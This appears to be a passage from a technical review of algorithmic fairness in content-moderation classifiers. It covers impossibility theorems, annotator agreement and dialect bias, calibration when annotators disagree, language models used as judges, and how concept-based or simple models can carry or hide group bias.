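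If base rates differ, however, a classifier with equal precision and equal false negative rates across groups must have unequal false positive rates. Chouldechova applied this to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also accurately, that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those base rates, equal precision and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widened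 the gap further.

### Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a share v of the people with score v are positive.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who are really negative have the same average score in both groups.
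- **Balance for the positive class:** people who are really positive have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof takes only a few steps. Suppose a group has N members, μ of them positive. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in each bin add up to the number of positive people in it, so all the scores in the group add up to μ. Let x be the average score of negative people and y the average score of positive people. Then

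(N − μ)x + μy = μ

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the two equations describe different lines, which meet only at x = 0 and y = 1, where prediction is perfect.

For example, suppose 200 of A's 1,000 comments are toxic, compared with 400 of B's 1,000. If harmless comments in both groups have an average score of 0.10, calibration requires toxic comments to average 0.60 in A and 0.85 in B. Changing the average for harmless comments changes the size of this gap, but the gap disappears only when harmless comments score 0 and toxic comments score 1.

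The theorem applies to any scores, including ones people assign, so a classifier with readable features is still subject to it. But in the invented forum both groups have a base rate of 20%, so the theorem doesn't explain the unfairness there. The forum could meet all three conditions by giving every comment a score of 0.20, but those scores would be useless. The forum would do better to look for a feature that separates friendly swearing from insults.

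Even with equal base rates, calibrating each group does not produce balance. After separate calibration, toxic comments on the forum have an average score of 0.65 in group A and 0.33 in group B, while harmless ones average 0.09 and 0.17. Each group's pair of averages satisfies the equation above, which allows many different pairs for the same base rate.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, extended the theorem to scores that only partly meet the conditions. They consider two weighted gaps between groups, one in scores among people with the same true label and the other in true rates among people with the same score. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population, these gaps always add up to the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the positive cases and its share of the negative cases.

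On the invented forum, with its original scores, B writes half of the toxic comments and half of the harmless ones, so the two gaps must sum to 0. They are +0.024 and −0.024. B's harmless comments get higher scores than A's, and B's comments are less often toxic at the same score. So a sum of 0 doesn't mean a classifier is fair. When base rates differ, greater accuracy shrinks the sum. In tests on COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and also raised the total.

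### Relaxing the conditions

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that when groups have different base rates, an imperfect classifier that is calibrated within each group can equalise only one measure of error between them, such as the average score of people whose true label is negative. Their method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-served group with that group's base rate. This keeps the scores calibrated but makes them less informative.

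The forum could use this method after calibrating each group, but it would have to replace 70% of A's scores with 0.20. That would bring A's average scores to 0.33 for toxic comments and 0.17 for harmless ones, the same as B's. Both averages match only because the base rates are equal. Members of B would gain nothing, and the forum would lose most of its information about A. Pleiss and colleagues raise the same objection to their own method. They also found cases where it cannot work, such as COMPAS data, where equalising the average scores of people who did not reoffend would have required scores for one group that were worse than giving everyone the base rate.

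In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require calibrated scores, but they require equal error rates only for the decisions made from those scores at one shared threshold. This avoids the conflict between the two requirements, and on COMPAS it eliminated the gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Their result doesn't contradict that of Pleiss and colleagues, who equalised average scores rather than decisions.

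The approach works only if the features are informative enough for precision in each group to reach the threshold. The forum cannot meet this condition at a threshold of 0.5 unless it stops flagging altogether, because at most 40% of its flags in B can be correct. And when base rates differ, equal error rates still leave the groups with unequal precision.

Another reply is that operators rarely need exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed precision and both error rates to differ by up to five percentage points between groups. Many combinations of these rates were then possible, as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that nearly meeting all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but had not calculated how much a practical tolerance would allow.

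The three criteria are harder to meet together when the base rate is low, as it usually is in moderation. In Bell and colleagues' real data from a Ukrainian-language exam, the base rates were 4% for female students and 11% for male students, and no selection of students met all three criteria without losing precision. In mathematics, many selections did, even though the gap between base rates was wider, at 40% for rural students and 28% for urban ones. The search used the true outcomes, so finding such a selection does not show that anyone could train a classifier to make the same choices.

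A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. False positive rates of 2% and 7% are within a five-point tolerance, but the classifier flags the second group's harmless comments 3.5 times as often.

All these results treat the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption and finds that equal error rates and equal precision can hold together when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Commenters might reword their posts, for example.

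### Choosing a criterion

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one condition over the others, and the choice depends on what happens after a flag. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives people rated high risk a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between groups equals the difference in false positive rates times the extra length of the penalty. If the forum suspended authors for seven days after every flag, a harmless comment would lead to an average suspension of 2.1 days in B and 0.35 days in A. Equal false positive rates are therefore a natural requirement for a system that removes posts or suspends users.

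When a flag brings help, missing someone who needs it is the more serious mistake. Bell and colleagues suggest comparing false negative rates in such cases, which would include the triage of urgent messages. Calibration within groups matters most when a person reads the score. If 80% of messages scored 0.53 are truly positive in one group but only 40% are in another, a moderator who knows this has a reason to treat the groups differently.

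Adding more criteria would not certify that a classifier is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that any finite list of such criteria can be satisfied while another is violated, even when base rates are equal. They count any difference between the groups' data as a violation, even one as harmless as how often each group mentions football. They conclude that developers should choose criteria for the people a system affects, such as equal error rates in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring.

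### Opaque classifiers that are fair and calibrated

A classifier can also fail the interpretability tests and still be fair and calibrated. Suppose the forum replaces its word list with a classifier that represents each comment as 3,000 numbers with no written definitions. In each group, it gives 200 comments a score of 0.80, and 160 of them are toxic. It gives the other 800 a score of 0.05, and 40 of them are toxic. In both groups, the false positive rate is 5%, the false negative rate is 20%, and each score matches the proportion of comments that are toxic. But annotators have no definitions to apply, so the classifier cannot pass the agreement test.

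Some opaque classifiers may become calibrated within groups without special effort. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) reports that low prediction error often implies calibration by group, under very general conditions. Calibration by group would not make the groups' error rates equal, as the separately calibrated forum shows. An operator can check both calibration and error rates using only the scores, the true labels and the commenters' groups. But if the classifier is opaque, the operator cannot tell a commenter which property of the comment led to the flag.

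## Where agreement between annotators hides group differences

The word list in the invented forum had a kappa of 1 because a program matched the words exactly. A feature such as "expresses anger" requires interpretation, and a single kappa for all texts can hide problems in how annotators label a minority's texts. Kappa can be high because annotators agree on the majority's texts, which outnumber the rest, or because they misread the minority's texts in the same way. When annotators disagree, developers often use a majority vote to choose the label, which removes the disagreement from the training data.

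### Kappa by subgroup

Suppose two annotators judge whether a feature is present in 900 texts by members of a majority group and 100 by members of a minority group. The feature is present in half of each group's texts, and each annotator answers yes half the time.

| | Texts | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 95% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Minority | 100 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
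| All | 1,000 | 90.5% | 50% | 0.81 |

The feature easily passes Wang and colleagues' threshold of 0.70, although the annotators agree on the minority's texts no more often than they would by chance. Because chance agreement is the same in both groups, the pooled kappa is 0.90 times the majority's share of the texts. The feature would pass as long as the minority wrote no more than 22% of the texts.

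Computing kappa separately for each group would expose the problem, but each group needs a fair number of texts. With 100 texts and a true kappa of 0, estimates would typically fall between −0.2 and 0.2. Wang and colleagues had people apply each definition to 25 texts, and a group that writes 10% of all texts would contribute only two or three of the 25.

A lower kappa in one group also doesn't prove that annotators labeled that group's texts less accurately, because kappa depends on how common the feature is. If two annotators each independently mislabel 5% of the texts in every group, their kappa is 0.81 in a group where half the texts have the feature and 0.45 in a group where 5% do.

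Pooling can even produce a high kappa when kappa is 0 in both groups. Suppose half the texts are in a dialect, and both annotators ignore the content of the texts. Each marks a random 95% of the dialect texts and a random 5% of the others as hostile. They agree on 90.5% of the texts (0.95² + 0.05²), and each marks half of all texts as hostile, so the pooled kappa is again 0.81. Within each half, chance alone predicts 90.5% agreement, so kappa is 0. The pooled kappa is high only because both annotators label texts by dialect.

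*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling scores across tasks can hide how much reliability differs between them. Six language models scored items from six test collections. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement between numerical scores. When the models scored from 0 to 5, their reliability was 0.944 for all tasks pooled, but only 0.573 for summaries and 0.632 for answers to open-ended questions. Twelve human raters reached 0.930 and 0.899 on those two tasks.

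Li and colleagues also compared the models' scores with those of the six men and six women separately. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.839 with the men and 0.831 with the women. On a 0–10 scale, it was 0.751 with the men and 0.805 with the women. The raters were few and all graduate students, so these gaps are weak evidence about men and women in general.

### Annotators who misread the same texts

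Calculating kappa separately for each subgroup doesn't reveal mistakes that annotators share. If two annotators misread the same friendly messages in an unfamiliar dialect as hostile, their kappa for that dialect can still be 1.

Research on African American English suggests this happens in practice. People who don't speak the dialect often perceive it as obscene or offensive, which *Rejected Dialects* (2025) attributes mainly to historical discrimination against African Americans. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the early evidence from hate-speech datasets. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that toxic labels in widely used datasets correlated with markers of the dialect. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive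 when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Since the tweets were the same, some of the original labels must have come from how people read the dialect without that information. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so one careless team of annotators is unlikely to explain the bias.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Race mattered less than beliefs. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59.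 A panel of people with similar beliefs could therefore agree closely, whatever their race, and still give labels that other people would reject.

Language models also misread dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. Eighteen of the models labeled the African American English messages toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 labeled them angry more often, by an average of 15 points. The largest gap, 77 points, was for "professional" tone. Someone could defend the gap in professional tone because many employers expect standard English, but the gap in anger is a misreading because changing a message's dialect doesn't make it angrier.

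The 19 models included GPT-4o-mini, which Wang and colleagues use to label features, and a model from DeepSeek, which also made their examining model. The feature "expresses anger" could therefore pass their agreement screen and still have wrong values for many texts in the dialect. Törnberg thinks that switching models will not reliably remove the bias, and that comparing a model's labels with a small human-labelled sample is unlikely to reveal it. The toxicity and anger results come from only 20 pairs of messages, which Törnberg constructed from a list of grammatical features, so the gap could be larger or smaller on real posts.

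### Majority votes

Suppose 20% of the people in an annotator pool recognise a phrase as an insult and the other 80% do not. If three randomly chosen people label the phrase by majority vote, it gets the label "insult" 10% of the time. With five people the figure is 6%, and with nine it is 2%. Larger panels give more repeatable labels, but those labels reflect the minority's reading less often.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels matched those labels on 80% of the undisputed test posts but only 58% of the disputed ones. On the disputed posts, about 70% of its answers matched the majority and 30% matched an annotator who disagreed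 with the majority.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the splits between "hate speech" and "offensive". HateXplain also records which words each annotator relied on, and annotators who chose different labels often highlighted the same words. In 58% of such pairs, the annotators shared at least half of their highlighted words, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Still, three votes are too few to rule out a misreading of any one post. The dataset also has no information about the annotators' identities, and an annotator who was outvoted may not belong to a minority group.

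Disagreement can be even more common when annotators grade severity. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) uses 106,618 Instagram comments, each rated by five annotators as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. It focuses on 9,553 comments that at least three annotators considered cyberbullying and for which one severity level had the most votes. All five annotators chose the same level for only 4.1% of those comments.

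Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, so Bisharat and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average disagreement between answers to the same text, and D_e is the average disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the answers among the texts. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For two annotators who answer yes or no, alpha is almost the same as kappa. Both are 0.70 for the two annotators who marked threats in 100 comments. On an ordered scale, alpha can count a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" as larger than one between "mild" and "moderate".

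Alpha was 0.32 for all the Instagram comments and 0.19 for severity in the subset of 9,553. The second figure is lower partly because the subset excludes the easy cases that nearly everyone considers harmless. Annotators disagreed most about comments that attacked someone's gender, so majority labels discard the most information about those comments.

Annotators who all belong to the group concerned may still disagree on a label. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as signs of friendship or pride. Members of LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities each labelled 100 posts containing a slur against their own community. Their agreement was low, with alpha values of 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs. The annotators also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to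 the community, and whether they would if the author were an outsider. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores matched the answers about outsiders better than the answers about members.

The study shows that a majority vote within a community can leave out the views of some members. Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, so the results cannot tell us what these communities think in general.

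### Calibration when people disagree

Majority labels also distort calibration measurements. Suppose 70% of people would call each of 100 comments toxic, and a model scores every comment 0.70. The majority label is "toxic" for all 100, so the model's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. A model that scored every comment 1.00 would have an ECE of 0, even though 30% of people disagree with each of its answers.

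Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated the problem on about 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. An ideal predictor, which gave each answer its exact share of the votes, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary trained model, had a lower, and so better, ECE of 0.14, although its probabilities were much further from the votes.

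Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the votes on each text. Their strictest measure, DistCE, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probability for each answer and the share of people who chose it. For a yes-or-no question, this is the absolute difference between the model's probability of yes and the share of people who said yes. EntCE compares the model's uncertainty with the disagreement among annotators, and RankCS measures how often the model ranks the answers in the same order as the votes do. The ideal predictor gets a perfect result on all three.

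The choice of measure affects which repairs seem to work. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a single number to make its probabilities more or less extreme. It reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but it reduced the average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22, and the number of texts with almost no error fell.

An evaluator could keep ECE and use one randomly chosen annotator's answer as the label for each text. If 70% of people called each comment toxic, a model that scores every comment 0.70 would then be correctly rated as well calibrated. But it would also seem well calibrated if 50% of people called each comment in one half of the set toxic and 90% called each comment in the other half toxic, because ECE averages over comments with similar scores. In that second case, DistCE would be 0.20 for every comment.

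DistCE needs many votes per text. If 70% of all potential annotators would choose a label, the share among five annotators will differ from that by 17 percentage points on average, so even a perfect model would appear to have a sizeable error. With 100 annotators, the average difference is about 4 points. More votes don't show whether people disagree about the text or some of them weren't paying attention. The objection to majority labels is also weaker in triage when later events show whether a patient needed urgent care.

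Bisharat and colleagues tested how much of the annotators' disagreement a classifier can reproduce. They used the Brier score, which here is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual vote shares:

| Classifier | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| With an adjustment fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
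| Trained on vote shares, with the same adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated limit with five votes per comment | 0.069 | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from adjusting the probabilities after training, which an operator could do without retraining the classifier. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, the adjustment fitted to vote shares did no better than temperature scaling. Bisharat and colleagues also ranked comments by a model's uncertainty to predict which ones people would dispute. A disputed comment ranked above an undisputed one only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

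The Instagram data do not identify the annotators, so the comparison of men and women uses EPIC, the irony dataset. Men labeled 32% of the texts ironic and women 30%, but the men's majority label differed from the women's on 26% of the texts. Comparing only the overall rates would have missed almost all of this disagreement. Training on vote shares gave a Brier score 0.007 lower for men's labels and 0.005 lower for women's than adjusting a classifier trained on majority labels. The gap between men and women did not narrow. It was 0.037 with the adjusted classifier and 0.038 with the one trained on vote shares.

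A shared classifier cannot close such a gap completely, because it gives each text one set of probabilities and the groups' vote shares differ. Part of the gap may be noise, since small or divided groups have less precise vote shares. Because EPIC is about irony, the result doesn't show how large the gap would be for cyberbullying.

Calibrating to votes also makes the score depend on who votes. Suppose 20% of group A and 80% of group B consider a comment toxic. The correct score is 0.26 if the annotator pool has nine members of A for every member of B and 0.50 if it has equal numbers, and neither score matches the rate in either group.

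### Language models as annotators

Developers often use language models to label texts or judge other models' answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, using about 541,000 judgments. The models chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared these choices with human or reference labels. On MT-Bench, which uses expert preferences, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. A judge that agreed with the experts about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. The average gap was 24 points on a second benchmark and 10 on a third.

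Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but the correction for chance seems too small to explain all of it. If three answers are equally common, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw agreement figure excludes comparisons that the experts called ties, so part of the gap probably comes from how the judges handled ties.

They also had 16 of the judges repeat their judgments and compare the same answers in the opposite order. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so it almost always repeated its verdicts. But the share of comparisons won by the answer in one position was 19 points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points. None of the other 14 judges had both a reliability above 0.95 and a bias above 10 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of only 0.4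 points. High repeatability is still weak evidence of correct judgment, because a model that always misread a dialect as angry would also be perfectly repeatable.

How much additional models help depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of φ, the models are worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine models worth 2.2. At that correlation, no number of additional models could bring the total above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right on only 90.9% of the items. However, the "right" answer was the majority vote of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be readings that a minority of people would defend.

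Models also share errors on questions with more definite answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On one set of general-knowledge questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time.

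When models make the same errors, several organisations can misjudge the same person. The same researchers simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if every firm had ranked the CVs at random. Many of these repeated rejections could be legitimate, since all the firms were looking for the same qualifications. But if every model misreads an applicant's dialect, applying to another firm would not avoid the error.

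Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without labelled data. An evaluator asks two models separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In the paper's tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and an evaluator could infer a rate of at least 11% from the contradictions alone. The method cannot detect consistent mistakes, such as when two models both call a friendly message hostile and deny that it is friendly.

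### What clearer rules can fix

Low agreement may simply mean that the instructions are vague. People can easily disagree about whether a comment is "toxic", but probably less about whether it threatens physical harm. The sarcasm results support this explanation, since people agreed far more about the narrow definitions from Wang and colleagues' method than about the broader concepts from the Text Bottleneck Model. But the two methods measured different features, so the comparison does not show how much clearer wording alone would help.

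Some evidence also suggests that disagreement often has little to do with group membership. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed two annotation datasets and found no annotator characteristic with a lasting effect of its own. Properties of the text mattered more, although in one dataset the effect of age depended on ideology. Older people gave lower offensiveness ratings than younger people among the more conservative annotators, but higher ratings among liberals. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, likewise cautions that a person's group does not reliably predict their labels. If annotators were guessing about a minority's texts because the instructions were vague, a clearer definition could raise kappa for those texts as well.

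Written criteria do not settle every case. The Instagram annotators had a definition and an example for each severity level and still rarely agreed unanimously. More examples might have helped, since one per level leaves many cases uncovered. But the HateXplain annotators who highlighted the same words and chose different labels seem to have disagreed about where hate speech begins. A stricter rule could make them agree, but whoever wrote it would decide whose boundary to use.

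A clear rule can still treat groups unequally. The rule "contains a word on list L" needs no interpretation, yet it treated the two groups in the invented forum very differently. Other rules are clear but need information that annotators lack. A platform could tell annotators to report a slur unless the author belongs to the group it targets, but someone who sees only the post often cannot tell whether the author does.

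## Whether readable features and explanations reveal or reduce group bias

Readable features can still hide group bias, because a feature can carry information about a group without naming it. An auditor would notice a feature such as "mentions a Muslim person", but could miss the bias in "contains a word on list L", which doesn't refer to the comment's author. In the invented forum, the classifier built on the list L feature flagged harmless comments from group B six times as often as those from group A.

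### Separation from what?

Researchers use the word "disentangled" for three kinds of separation. Label disentanglement separates a feature from the target label, and Wang, Xu and Yang test for it with a correlation limit. Factor disentanglement separates the underlying properties of a text or image from one another, so that one feature might record a comment's topic and another its dialect. The third kind separates a feature from a sensitive attribute, such as the writer's race or gender, and is the only one aimed at group bias.

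The forum's word list has a correlation of 0.55 with the label, and it can't be entangled with other features because it is the only one. Its correlation with group membership is 0.22, because 40% of B's comments contain a listed word and only 20% of A's do. In the second forum, where harmless swearing was equally common in both groups, the correlation with group membership is 0. Measuring this correlation would therefore have distinguished the unfair classifier from the fair one, which neither interpretability test could do.

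However, removing all information about groups forces a classifier to make errors when the groups' toxicity rates differ. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) points out that if the features are independent of group membership, every decision rule built on them selects the same share of each group, which meets the criterion of equal flag rates. If groups A and B each have 1,000 comments, with 200 toxic in A and 400 in B, a classifier that flags 300 in each group must flag at least 100 harmless comments from A and miss at least 100 toxic ones from B.

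### Separate factors and fair predictions

Factor disentanglement might still reduce group bias indirectly. If topic and dialect are in different features, a classifier that needs only the topic can learn to ignore the dialect. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, using 12,600 models trained on images of simple objects with known properties, such as shape, colour and size. Each model had learned, without labels, to summarise an image as a short list of numbers. The researchers trained classifiers to predict one property from these numbers, treated another property as the sensitive attribute, and measured how much the predictions depended on it.

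The predictions could still be unfair even though the two properties were always independent of each other. Locatello and colleagues proved that this can happen even with the best possible classifier. For example, suppose a forum receives equal numbers of comments in English and German, and half the comments in each language are threats, but the classifier's features detect threats only in English. Each detected threat gets a score of 1. The remaining comments are all the German ones and the harmless English ones. A third of these are threats, so each gets a score of 1/3. The average score is then 2/3 in English and 1/3 in German, although threats are equally common in both languages.

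Locatello and colleagues found that the distribution of predictions shifted by as much as 15% to 25% with the sensitive attribute on five of the seven image collections. Models with more disentangled representations generally gave fairer predictions, according to five of the six disentanglement scores they tried. These models were also more accurate, which might have explained the result, but a weaker link mostly remained among models of similar accuracy. The finding is a correlation across one set of models, and they warn that other methods could give different results.

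The assumption that the target and the sensitive attribute are independent rarely holds for people. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models on images in which two properties were correlated, such as an object's size and viewing angle. They scored how hard it was to separate the two properties in a model's representation. For size and angle, the score rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.38 with the strongest, while the typical score for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The increase was much smaller on two other image collections. Predictions also became less fair as the correlation grew.

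This failure occurs because the models are trained to reproduce their data, in which some properties are correlated. Tall people, for example, usually have long feet, so a model that stored height and foot length as independent numbers would treat tall people with tiny feet as common. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model can match correlated data perfectly only if it mixes the correlated properties together. They also found that the usual disentanglement scores, which cover all the properties at once, can miss this mixing.

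Träuble and colleagues reduced the score for that pair from 0.38 to 0.17 by using the true size and angle of just 100 images. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one property often separated the properties completely and greatly reduced unfairness. Such pairs are harder to obtain for data about people, because nobody can change a person's race and leave everything else the same. Researchers can write the same message in two dialects, as Törnberg did, but they have to assume that the meaning has not changed.

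### Concepts that carry group information

Unlike the numbers in these image models, the concepts in a concept bottleneck model have names, so a developer could in principle read the list and delete the ones related to a group. But the remaining concepts can still identify the group together, even if each is only a weak clue. Suppose a classifier has 21 yes-or-no features, about the median number for the method of Wang, Xu and Yang, and each is present in 60% of group B's comments and 40% of group A's. Guessing a comment's group from one feature would be right 60% of the time. If the features are independent within each group, guessing from the majority of them would be right 83% of the time.

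*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of leakage in images rather than text. The models recognised 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling, in 20,792 pictures of men and women. GPT-3 generated the concepts, which were mostly objects and places, and another model scored how well each concept matched each picture. A final layer predicted the activity from these scores.

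Tong and colleagues measured bias amplification, which is how much better a person's gender can be predicted from the model's answers than from the true activities with the same amount of random error added. It was 8.2% for the concept model and 8.7% for an opaque network built on the same image encoder, so the named concepts brought only a small gain in fairness. The concept model was also less accurate, at 41.5% against 44.1%.

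When Tong and colleagues trained the model to predict gender instead of activities, some of the most useful concepts were obvious, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but others were less so, such as "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". They then deleted the 46 concepts that a language model had rated most biased and retrained the activity model, but it became no fairer. They suspect that the new model learned gender from the remaining concepts. Setting concepts to zero in the finished model, without retraining, reduced bias amplification by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points and accuracy by about 0.6 points.

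Such information can be spread across many weak concepts, as in the classification of one picture of frying. The model used 332 concepts, and the strongest, including "a stove" and "a kitchen", made sense. But the weakest 307 together contributed about as much as the top eight, and with only the top 25, the model changed its answer to "cooking". A person who read only the first few concepts would therefore have had a plausible explanation that did not account for the decision.

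Keeping only the strongest concepts for each picture worked better than deleting biased ones. This method reduced bias amplification to 6.3%, at an accuracy of 42.7%, when combined with training that penalised the model if a second model could guess the person's gender from its answers. The features of Wang, Xu and Yang are less exposed to one part of the problem, because yes-or-no answers have no decimals that could carry extra information. Several features together can still reveal a group, as the example with 21 features shows.

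Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, studied toxic comments using a model that learns its own concepts inside a language model. Other language models name the concepts after training. The concepts affect the model's decisions. Removing those that most supported a correct "toxic" answer lowered that answer's probability by 0.35 on average, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it by only 0.003. Ranjbar and colleagues still caution that a concept bottleneck "is not automatically less biased", because the concepts can encode mentions of identity groups.

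They then trained a small set of parameters that strengthen or weaken individual concepts, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The goal was to reduce false alarms on comments that mention a group and to keep scores stable when the group changes.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment without a group mention outranks a harmless one with a mention | 90% | 93% |
| Toxic comment with a group mention outranks a harmless one without a mention | 97% | 95% |
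| Average change in raw score when the group is swapped | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The model became less likely to rank harmless comments about a group too high, but slightly more likely to rank toxic ones too low. Its calibration, already poor, got worse, although its Brier score, another measure of its probabilities, improved slightly. The training procedure found the settings without using the concepts' names, so the gain came from having a small set of concepts to adjust, not from people being able to read them.

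### Simple models and disadvantaged groups

Readable classifiers usually leave information out, since people cannot follow hundreds of features at once. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that, under certain conditions, this harms a disadvantaged group as well as accuracy. They consider an organisation that ranks applicants for something desirable, such as a job, a loan or a college place. Their theorem needs these conditions:

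- An applicant's true value depends only on the features. Two applicants with the same features have the same value, whatever their groups.
- Valuable combinations of features are rarer in the disadvantaged group. Whenever one combination has a higher value than another, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants is also higher for that combination.
- Every combination occurs in both groups, and different sets of applicants do not have the same average value by coincidence.
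- The simple model sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring others, as a short decision tree does. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average value, and at least one cell mixes applicants of different values.

Under these conditions, some more complex model is at least as good as the simple one at every admission rate, and strictly better at some rate, in both the average value of the people admitted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group. The organisation can therefore replace the simple model without trading one goal against the other.

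Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose half the applicants are in an advantaged group A and half in a disadvantaged group D. Applicants with a strong essay have a value of 0.8 and the others 0.2, and 60% of A and 20% of D have a strong essay. A college that ignores essays gives everyone a score of 0.44. If it admits half the applicants at random, their average value is 0.44 and half of them come from D. If it instead admits the members of D with strong essays first, who are 10% of all applicants, and fills the other places at random, the average value rises to 0.48 and D's share rises to 56%.

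In the second part of the theorem, the college also learns each applicant's group. This information is useless to a college that reads the essays, because the essay already determines the applicant's value. But the simpler model, which ignores the essays, gives the college a reason to discriminate. A's average value is 0.56 and D's is 0.32, so a college that only wants the best class would admit everyone in A before anyone in D.

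Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a similar pattern in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on rules that stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks increased significantly when the rules took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the records relied more on race.

The theorem proves that a better complex model exists, but a developer might not find it by training an opaque classifier on real data. In the college example, the better model also uses group membership, which the law forbids in some settings. The theorem also covers only one kind of simple model, which gives each cell its average value. A weighted sum of features may not do this, so the theorem may not apply to it.

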